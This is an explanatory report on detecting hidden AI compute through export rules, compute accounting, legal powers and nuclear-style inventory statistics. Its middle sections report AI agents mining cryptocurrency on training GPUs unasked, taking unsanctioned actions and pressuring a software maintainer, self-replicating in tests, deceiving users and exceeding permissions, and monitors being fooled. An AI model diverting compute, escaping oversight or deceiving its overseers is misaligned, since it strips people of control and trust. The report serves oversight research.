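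The rule partly reverses a long-standing policy. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing over the internet was not an export. Data centers abroad could therefore serve customers in a country even if shipping the chips there required a license.

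Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data center can be in any foreign country. If it starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must get a license then. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.

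According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Under the worked example's assumptions, a cluster of that size would draw about 1 megawatt and take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be far too small for a satellite to find.

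The *Wall Street Journal* reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia were for ByteDance's use. They are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the limit. The rule might still not cover them if ByteDance uses them to choose which videos to show people. The bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. Whether a customer qualifies depends on what its chips are computing, which the provider can't see directly. The exemption therefore gives customers a reason to disguise other work as a recommender system.

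The rule requires data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Under the general export regulations, companies must also keep records of controlled transactions for five years. But the bureau's summary of the new rule does not mention logs of chip-hours or independent audits of data centers. The summary does include a reporting requirement for shipments to American-owned companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the five countries that now need licenses because of smuggling risk. Those reports, like the location records from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, cover where the chips go but not what they are used for.

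A customer could also try to stay below the limit by dividing its work among cloud companies. The bureau counts "linked data centers" together if their operators have networked them to share work as a single system. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies would not obviously exceed the limit at any of them, and each company would know only about its own 700. The rule does not provide for the shared reporting that Seferis and Fist assume.

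If operators comply, the American government will still learn a good deal from their license applications about which Chinese companies rent large amounts of compute abroad, and where. An inspector who found a data center serving such a company without a license could pursue a clear violation without proving what the chips were for. The rule would not help in this way with American, Saudi or French companies. It also does not seem to cover data centers inside the United States, since the bureau describes it as a control on exports to overseas sites.

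### Accounting for a company's own chips

The biggest AI developers either own their data centers or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that a company could not avoid oversight by calling its use of compute internal. But there is then no independent provider to keep the records. An overseer would have to rely on compute accounting, which means checking that the recorded uses of a set of chips add up to what the chips could have done:

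unexplained chip-hours = installed chips × hours − logged chip-hours − idle chip-hours.

In the worked example, 100,000 H100s provide 240 million chip-hours in a hundred days. If the logs account for 216 million and the chips were idle for 16.8 million, 7.2 million are unaccounted for. That is 3% of the total, equivalent to running 3,000 chips for the whole period, and is enough for a training run of just over 10²⁵ FLOP.

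Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP avoids the argument about efficiency, because each hour a chip spends on a job counts the same however fast the chip ran. But the overseer must then rely on the log for an accurate description of the job.

The most detailed scheme of this kind is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on November 17 for the AI Futures Project. Its main aim is to slow AI progress by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. Proving that a company has done this requires accounts of its compute use that outsiders can trust. Lifland, of the same group, explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that without them a company can get around any limit a government or an agreement places on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors.

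The company would first log every job in a database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that job started. For inference, it would include the model and the amount of text processed. The company would also keep a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids it. Auditors could not read the traffic covered by such contracts, which makes it a tempting place to hide other work.

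Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, publish the ratios it used, and sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgment. It would mainly separate "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, from everything else. Dean and Larsen would put any work that contributes to capabilities in the first group, even if it also improves safety. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline. Finally, the company would estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.

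Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the results. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example shows a company's compute before and after it agrees to slow down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
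| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the compute they used. The sample is more powerful than it looks. If 5% of the compute in that category really went to a disguised capabilities project, the chance that the project would appear among the 30 is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%,

and it would be almost certain to appear within a few reports. The company writes the descriptions, however, so an auditor would have to compare them with the code.

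Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial disclosures. Chief executives who might be liable for errors have good reason to check for them. Dean and Larsen still see a risk that executives will lie, or that employees will conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They are particularly worried that companies could slip, without explicit deception, into running work on chips left out of the accounts or classifying capabilities research as something else. They would therefore have each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

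An outside auditor would check all this, and could use sales records or location checks to confirm how many chips the company has. Without an independent count, a company could make its records add up by leaving out a building. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses the related problem of deciding what to count when measuring the compute used to develop a model. It proposes seven principles meant to make accounting rules practical and hard to game without discouraging developers from managing risks. For example, if safety tests counted toward a regulatory threshold, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them.

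### How much could 6% hide?

Dean and Larsen consider their basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% despite this pressure. This figure is a projection, not an audit result, and the proposal is less than three weeks old.

At a large company, a 6% error could hide a very large training run. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI was using 2.2 to 3.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, 6% would be 130,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. Under the worked example's assumptions, that much hardware could perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. That is about the size of the largest run on Epoch AI's list, and more than four times the compute used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. An audit of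 a company that size would need an error of no more than about 1% to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 0.1% to rule out one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The margin of error matters less for Dean and Larsen's purpose. In the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, they discuss a 15% cap on capabilities work, which they estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion" of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year if it began in January 2027. With an error of six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be at 21%. That would be a serious breach, but still far below the 66% in their example of a company that is not slowing down. Compute accounting could therefore show that a company had changed its priorities, but it would be too imprecise to rule out a secret training run.

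The idle share is also larger than the error, and a company could hide a secret run by recording it as idle time. Seven percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have been at least 150,000 H100-equivalents. An auditor could catch the false entry by checking electricity use, because working chips draw much more power than idle ones. At the earlier figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 150,000 busy H100s would draw almost 200 megawatts.

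### What American law lets the government demand

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids cloud providers that serve the public from volunteering a customer's records to the government, except in certain cases, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. Investigators can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, connection times and means of payment. For most other records, probably including how busy the chips were, they need at least a court order based on specific facts that connect the records to a criminal investigation. An unusual amount of computing might not meet that standard if no law forbids it.

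Congress could create a duty to report large training runs, as it has done for child sexual abuse material. The Act already allows providers to share such records with one another, though not the contents of customers' files. But competitors that exchange information about their customers may violate antitrust law, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on this.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, seems to allow a KYC law. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the main record-keeping rules for banks, and two years later it decided that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in a bank's records about them. In 2018 it declined to apply the same reasoning to a phone company's detailed history of a customer's movements. A bill for chip-hours looks more like a bank record, but it is less clear which ruling would apply to a second-by-second record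 of how a company's software behaves.

Officials would also have to give providers a chance to object. In 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police demand to see a hotel's guest register on the spot. It held that a hotel must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. It did not question the duty to keep the register.

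A developer that owns its chips has stronger protection because it also owns the logs and the building. The Court has allowed surprise inspections without a warrant in only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. Publishing what inspectors find could also cost the government money, because the Court held in 1984 that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets the company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A report that gives only percentages, like Dean and Larsen's, would reveal much less than the logs it is based on.

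Elsewhere, inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but they don't always need evidence that the owner has broken the law. In a 1978 case about workplace safety, the Court said an agency could get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the site under a neutral general plan. A law requiring inspection of every site with more than a set share of its chip-hours unaccounted for might qualify as such a plan. The government would then need to prove only that the site had exceeded that limit, but the owner could delay the inspection by challenging the warrant in court.

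## Would the sign reveal an AI system gathering compute on its own?

Unexplained compute use would probably not reveal an AI system gathering compute on its own until the system had grown large. The system would need only enough chips to run, which is far fewer than a secret project would need to train a model. A few racks can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. In the clearest reported case of an agent diverting its developer's chips, a network alarm alerted the staff.

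### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Such a system already exists as a finished model, so it can start work as soon as it has enough memory to hold its parameters:

chips per copy = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip.

The leading American laboratories do not publish the sizes of their models, but suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. It would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips would hold the model and 16 would leave 280 gigabytes free. One loaded copy can work on many tasks at once, just as one copy of a chatbot serves many users. If each task needs 14 gigabytes for the text in progress, 16 H100s could run 20 agents, meaning instances of the model that each carry out a long task with software tools.

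The table extends this estimate to larger numbers of chips. Its last column uses the assumptions of the earlier worked example.

| H100s | Why the number matters | Agents at once | Time to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unregistered | 20 | 500 years |
| 760 | Approximate limit in the American remote access rule | 950 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | Smallest site that satellites are supposed to find reliably | 12,500 | 10 months |
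| 29,000 | Enough for the training run in 100 days | 36,000 | 100 days |

These agent counts are rough. A model five times larger would cut them to a fifth, while shorter tasks would need less memory, so more agents would fit. But even if the counts are five times too high, a site too small for a satellite to find could run a couple of thousand agents continuously.

A threshold counted in training FLOP would miss all of them, because they do no training. Counting inference too would barely help. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model performs about two operations for every parameter it uses. If the model in the example uses 50 billion of its parameters per token and each agent writes 50 tokens a second, the 20 agents would perform

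2 × 50 billion × 50 × 20 = 10¹⁴ FLOP per second,

or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. Reading documents and code might multiply that by ten, and the total would still be only a thirtieth of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty bans training.

The agents also don't need to be close together, unlike the chips in a training run. A thousand agents could run in fifty buildings with 16 chips in each and coordinate by ordinary messages. Smuggled chips that dealers have scattered in small lots would work well for this.

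An AI system gathering compute on its own would look like a secret government project only if it tried to train a more capable successor. It would then need as many chips as a human developer using the same methods, and the records that might expose the government project could also expose the AI system's training effort.

### How close are models to copying themselves?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this ability with RepliBench, a set of evaluations covering four stages: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it, and staying there. Each task is a simplified version of one step, and no test covers the whole sequence.

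According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and compute than at the later stages. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer, because buying compute leaves a record with the seller before any copy of the model exists. In the first RepliBench tests, models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

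Some of the scores allow for repeated failure. In an earlier round, AISI reported that the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. A real system might not get ten tries if its first failure alerted somebody. AISI had also not seen any model try to replicate without being told to.

Later experiments combined the steps. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself to another machine in 33% of attempts. It needed only one A100, an older and slower chip than the H100, and a successful copy could repeat the process. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were copying a smaller model that anyone can download. To copy itself, either model would first have to steal its own parameters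 from its developer.

The smallest models might not need AI chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate.

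They estimate that such a population would double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody stopped it, one copy would become a million in two months. At about 5 watts per device, a million TV boxes would draw 5 megawatts, slightly more than would be used by the 2,900 H100s that could train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in a hundred days. No household would notice the difference on its bill, and no chip registry would list the devices. The copies would be slow and much less capable than a frontier model, but there would be no central site to switch off.

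### What alerted the staff

The case of diverted chips comes from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was using reinforcement learning to train an agent that writes and runs software. The firewall on Alibaba's cloud flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals. They then compared the alerts with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks did not require it.

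Compute accounting might well have missed this. The chips belonged to an approved training job, so a log of chip-hours could have shown no discrepancy while the agent mined cryptocurrency. A power meter would have shown the GPUs busy, as the company expected. The engineers found the cause only because they had detailed, moment-by-moment records of what the agent was doing.

The team describes the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools. The case therefore shows that an agent can divert compute without being told to, but it is weak evidence that the agent was acquiring resources for a longer-term purpose.

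Network traffic was also the first warning sign in a more serious incident at AISI in July 2026, although the agents were not seeking compute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times, with internet access and with some of the developers' safety filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused the code.

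On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from its research systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The agents' behavior had started on July 25. They worked on machines that AISI had given them, so compute-use records would have looked normal for all three days.

### Could an agent hide inside an AI company?

An AI company's own clusters may be the easiest place for an AI system to get compute, since the model and the chips are already there. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that as agents take over more of a developer's research, they might sabotage safety work and create an unauthorized internal deployment. Malicious code in the company's systems could then let harmful capabilities develop on its servers.

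METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how likely this was in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the models it studied are now well behind the frontier.

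The conclusion about hiding assumes that the company is already investigating, so something must first make it suspicious. Compute totals are unlikely to raise that suspicion. By the estimate in the table, 10,000 agents would need 8,000 H100s, less than 0.4% of even the lower estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The best audit that Dean and Larsen think achievable might have an error of about 6%, some sixteen times the agents' share.

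A company would do better to check who approved each job than to check whether the hours add up. A job that no employee can explain is suspicious even if it uses only 16 chips. This check would have failed in the Alibaba case, where the agent worked inside an approved job, so the company also needs to monitor what its agents do. Such monitoring already catches many harmful actions, according to METR, but its quality varies. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models need to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so a company can read that reasoning much as it could have read the notes.

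### Which record would show it first?

The likeliest source of the first warning depends on how the system gets its compute.

| Source of compute | Record likely to give the first warning | What could prevent a warning |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider | Customer and payment checks | The customer appears genuine |
| Somebody else's machines | The owner's network alerts or cloud bill | The owner does not check them |
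| The developer's own chips | Network alerts, job approvals, agents' transcripts | An approved job covers the work |
| Home devices | Traffic data at internet providers and security firms | Each device sends very little |
| People training a model in secret | Chip sales, power use or satellite images | The site has a plausible commercial purpose |

Customer checks are the most promising of these for an overseer because they apply before the system has any chips and work at any scale. But they have to cover small customers. If they applied only above a threshold chosen for training, a system could avoid them by renting 16 chips from each of several providers.

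A power reading would rarely be the first sign, because 16 H100s draw no more power than many ordinary businesses. At a developer's data center, agents that took over busy chips might hardly change the site's total power use. A meter would help only if they took over many chips that the company had recorded as idle.

Outsiders would probably learn of an anomaly inside a company only if the company told them. The Alibaba-linked team and AISI both chose to publish their findings. State disclosure laws can reveal only the incidents that a company has discovered and judged serious enough to report. Regular outside assessments like METR's are another way for outsiders to learn of anomalies, but they depend on the companies' consent.

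### A late sign, or one that no system could avoid?

Unexplained compute use is a late sign of misalignment because a system can misbehave long before it seeks more chips. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their users or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. People could have detected the deception by reading the transcripts, but not by counting chips.

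Unexplained compute use may also be a weak sign, because it can only reveal a system that uses compute beyond what people chose to give it. A popular misaligned model could run on hundreds of thousands of chips with its developer's approval, all of them recorded. It could influence its users, or the research it was doing for its developer, without using any unauthorized chips.

Watching compute could still help, because a system trying to overpower human institutions from outside would find it hard to stay small. Its rivals would include companies with millions of chips, so it would have to run many more agents or train better models, and both take hardware that somebody else owns or sells. One percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 275,000 agents by the earlier estimate. A system could hardly acquire that much without unpaid bills,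 stolen capacity or a series of unusual new customers. Once governments knew about the system, they could press suppliers to cut it off.

This argument is strongest for systems that need frontier models on data center chips. It weakens as smaller models become more capable, because the same number of chips then supports more dangerous work. Even so, if an overseer could account for every cluster above 1,000 H100s, a rogue system could run no more than about 1,250 agents at any unexamined site. The system could spread across many smaller sites, but each additional supplier or hacked owner might notice.

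## How large must a gap be before it means something?

A gap means something only when it is well above the margin of error of the count behind it. The error in a count of all the world's AI chips would probably be larger than the project an overseer was looking for, so a gap in the worldwide total is a poor warning sign. A count of one buyer's chips can be accurate enough for a much smaller gap to matter.

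### Subtracting one uncertain number from another

To estimate how many chips were hidden, an overseer would start with all the chips that factories had ever made and subtract the ones it could account for:

unexplained compute = estimated production − declared stock − retired stock.

Retired stock means chips that have failed or that their owners have scrapped. All three terms are in H100-equivalents, and all three are uncertain. If their errors are unrelated, the typical error of the result, which statisticians call its standard error, is

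error of the gap = √(production error² + declaration error² + retirement error²).

Suppose factories have made 202 million H100-equivalents, and owners have declared 197 million and retired 2 million. The gap is 3 million. If the production figure is typically off by 2 million and each of the others by 1 million, the gap has a standard error of about 2.4 million, which is less than the errors' sum of 4 million because they sometimes cancel. If nobody had hidden any chips and the errors followed a bell curve, about one count in nine would still show a gap of 3 million or more.

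Small differences in how long chips last before they are retired can produce a large gap. Suppose that production has always grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate at which new installations have grown since 2024, and that every chip fails at the same age. Then 0.4% of all chips ever made have failed if chips last six years, and 2.6% have failed if they last four. On 202 million chips, the difference is more than 4 million. For the error to be 1 million, as in the example, the overseer must therefore know the average life of a chip to within about half a year.

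The formula gives misleading results when errors are related, as they often are. When Epoch AI modeled smuggling in 2025, it divided the year into three periods. Treating them as independent would have made the year's total look too certain, so the group gave all three a shared error. In a chip balance, a shared error can also hide a gap. If the overseer estimates production from the manufacturers' sales records and builds its registry from the same records, a chip sold off the books will be missing from both, and the balance won't show the gap.

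### How nuclear inspectors treat missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. They call the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the definition as

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books, and the closing stock is the amount found in a physical inventory. At a site that handles only separate, countable items, the result should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. Inspectors expect some discrepancy at a plant that processes material in bulk, because every measurement has an error.

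AI chips can fall into either category. Chips with serial numbers in a known building are items. If a register lists 100,000 and an inspector finds 99,000, the owner has to explain the missing thousand, even though they are only 1% of the total. But total world production and the number of FLOP in a company's logs are both estimates, so an overseer would have to treat them more like plutonium in solution.

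For bulk material, Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes a series of results for material unaccounted for (MUF) as a bell curve. A diversion shifts the center of the curve, and inspectors try to detect the shift. If the shift is small compared with the curve's width, most of the results from a plant that is diverting material could equally have come from one that is not.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula as

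E = 3.29 × σ × A,

where σ is the relative uncertainty of the plant's measurements and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between physical inventories. The number 3.29 is twice 1.645. An alarm set at 1.645 standard errors above zero will go off at an honest plant 5% of the time. For a real loss to set it off 95% of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level.

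The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it calls a significant quantity. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula in 1990 to a large reprocessing plant planned for Rokkasho in Japan. With a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year, E came to 246 kilograms, more than thirty times the goal. The same test applied to the chip balance above, with its standard error of 2.4 million, would reliably detect only gaps of about 8 million chips or more, equal to eighty clusters of the size in the worked example.

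### The 69 kilograms at Tokai

A fuel plant at Tokai in Japan shows that a large discrepancy can turn out to be harmless, and that it can take a long time to find out. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, the operators noticed that an unusual amount of plutonium powder was sticking to the equipment and collecting in cracks and corners. PNC, which ran the plant, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on an instrument to measure this residue in place, but the instrument's readings had an uncertainty of about 15%.

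By 1994 the discrepancy had reached about 69 kilograms, more than eight times the significant quantity. An error of 15% on that amount is about 10 kilograms, so even if all the missing plutonium was residue, the IAEA could not use the instrument to rule out that somebody had taken enough for a bomb. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the sealed boxes around the equipment and measure the contents directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing boxes, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

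Statistics could not have settled that question, because the instrument was too imprecise and the doubt was about what was inside the boxes. Counting again would not have helped much either. Sandia's model assumes that even measurement biases behave like random errors over enough time, but the residue at Tokai kept building up, so the error grew in the same direction for years. A chip registry could have the same problem if, for example, owners routinely failed to report broken chips.

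In January 2003 Japan disclosed an even larger discrepancy at its Tokai reprocessing plant, where 206 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 3% of all the plutonium processed there since 1977, had never shown up in measurements. A few months later officials attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to scraps of fuel casing and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could have calculated such precise figures, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. A chip owner that blamed missing chips on breakdowns would face the same doubt unless it had kept the broken chips.

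A discrepancy can also reflect a real but accidental loss. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked for eight months before anyone noticed, spilling liquid that contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety instruments were not working, and the first warning came from the department that kept the plutonium accounts. But in February 2005, after the leak had begun, an audit had reported 29.6 kilograms unaccounted for across the Sellafield site, and the operator had insisted that this did not mean any material had left its plants. The operator was probably right about that figure, since such discrepancies were common. But staff who are used to explaining discrepancies away may be slow to recognize one that matters.

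### What Plan A expects to miss

*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and the deal in Plan A rests on that estimate. The AI Futures Project also published a supplement about covert projects, which considers a scenario where China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The group estimates that if both the diversion and the American effort to stop it were competent, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is an 80% interval, so the group thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

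In the scenario, the world has a stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The table applies the same percentages to that stock and to the 22 million that existed at the end of 2025.

| Share of world stock | Scenario, early 2029 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end for a diversion) | 200,000 | 22,000 |
| 1.4% (high end for a diversion) | 2.8 million | 310,000 |
| 1.5% (chips nobody traces) | 3 million | 330,000 |

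The untraced chips would fill thirty clusters of 100,000 chips in the scenario and three at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 during 2026, it will reach about 55 million chips, and 1.5% of that would fill eight clusters. A search that met Plan A's expectations would therefore leave more chips unaccounted for than a frontier training run needs. To detect one missing cluster of 100,000 chips by the IAEA's test, the overseer would need a standard error of about 30,000 chips. That is 0.015% of the scenario's stock, or 0.14% of the stock at the end of 2025.

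Governments are far from tracing 98.5% of the world's compute today. The best public map of AI data centers covers about 46% of working compute. Smuggled chips alone make up an estimated 3% of the world's stock, twice the share expected to remain untraced under Plan A.

The percentages also depend on whose chips the overseer counts. *Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5% both to all existing chips and to China's own. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 9% of the world's total. If China hid 1.4% of the world's compute, it would be hiding about 15% of its own. A 15% shortfall would be much easier to see than a 1.4% one, provided the overseer had a good record of what China had bought and made for itself.

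The group's central estimate for the diversion was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000. The scenario's designers also considered a covert project under a hydroelectric dam and concluded that it would probably fail.

They expect later detection to be very likely for a project of this size, though with less confidence than they have in the scenario's ending. By 2040, in the scenario, lie detectors and methods of auditing AI work without exposing its secrets have made both governments very confident that no covert project exists. Neither technology is ready for this now, so the estimate for the early years of a deal depends on ordinary intelligence work.

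In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario. The team's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used for AI research, so a covert project with 1.5 million chips would have a sixty-seventh as much compute. If each tenfold reduction had the same effect, the covert project's progress would be about 26 times slower, or 10 to 44 times slower across the interval.

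That calculation explains why the group can tolerate a gap of more than a million chips. It could be badly wrong if the covert project used the leading companies' methods, or if better methods mattered more than chips. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty in the estimate to the unknown pace of software progress.

China might obtain 1.4% of the world's compute without leaving "unambiguous evidence" but still leave plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as a front company with no offices or a shipment that never reached its buyer. An overseer willing to inspect on weaker evidence might catch some of these diversions, but would also inspect more innocent sites.

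### One hidden project among a thousand sites

Suppose that an overseer has a list of 1,000 industrial sites and that exactly one contains a hidden AI project. A test based on power use, for example, correctly flags 90% of hidden projects and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. It sounds like a good test. But 2% of 999 innocent sites is about 20, so the chance that any one flagged site is the project is

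0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%.

A government that treated a flag as proof would be wrong about 24 times out of 25. The flag is still useful because it cuts the list from 1,000 sites to about 21. That is few enough for the overseer to follow up with a more demanding test, such as a physical visit or a check of the owner's purchases. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a second flag is much more likely to be correct.

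| Tests that flag the site | Average number of innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the project | Chance that a flagged site is the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 90% | 4% |
| Two | 0.4 | 81% | 67% |
| Three | 0.008 | 73% | 99% |

Each additional test also gives a hidden project another chance to go undetected. An overseer who acted only after three positive results would miss more than a quarter of hidden projects.

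The two tests must be independent, meaning that they make mistakes for different reasons, and tests for hidden data centers often aren't. A cryptocurrency mine draws a lot of power and needs a lot of cooling, so it could fool both a power meter and a satellite. If the second test also flags half of the innocent sites flagged by the first, about ten innocent sites are flagged twice. The chance that a site flagged twice is the project is then only 7.5%, compared with 67% if the tests were independent. Even if the second test flags just one in ten of those innocent sites, the chance is 29%. A classified military data center would be even harder to rule out, because it could set off every sensor.

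Different tests can also tend to miss the same projects. A government with the skill to bury a data center and smooth its power use would probably think to buy the chips through a front company too. Such a careful project would escape several tests at once, even though the same tests would do well against careless projects. Exercises with volunteers or simulated projects might therefore make a set of tests look more dependable than it is.

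Reports from human sources can also share a single origin. Two intelligence agencies may report the same building because the same informant spoke to both, and a news story may repeat a leak from one of them. An overseer would need to know where each report came from before counting it as separate evidence.

The number of hidden projects matters as much as the accuracy of the tests. If one site in 10,000 hid a project, a site flagged by two independent tests would have only a 17% chance of being that site. The better an agreement deters cheating, the fewer hidden projects there are, and the more likely any particular alarm is to be false.

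A worldwide gap can also change how likely it seems that a hidden project exists. The odds change by the factor

e^[(g × d − d²/2) ÷ s²],

where g is the gap that the overseer observes, d is the size of the suspected diversion and s is the standard error. For the balance described earlier, with a gap of 3 million, a suspected diversion of 1.5 million and a standard error of 2.4 million, the factor is about 1.75. An overseer who had previously thought there was a 10% chance of such a diversion should now think it about 16%. The gap is twice the size of the suspected project, and yet it hardly changes the picture.

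### Choosing the threshold

An overseer could base the threshold on what it can measure or on what would be dangerous. The IAEA's old formula took the first approach. It set a goal that inspectors could meet, but at Rokkasho it would have allowed a loss of thirty significant quantities of plutonium to go unflagged. The agency no longer appears to use the formula. Lyman suggests that dropping it could be seen either as a move to stricter standards or as a way to hide how poor the measurements were.

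With a standard error of 2.4 million chips, neither approach gives a satisfactory answer. The table shows what would happen at different alarm levels.

| Alarm if the gap exceeds | False alarms when nothing is hidden | Chance of catching 1.5 million hidden chips | Chance of catching 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 89% |
| 1.5 million | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 million | 11% | 27% | 50% |
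| 4 million | 5% | 15% | 34% |

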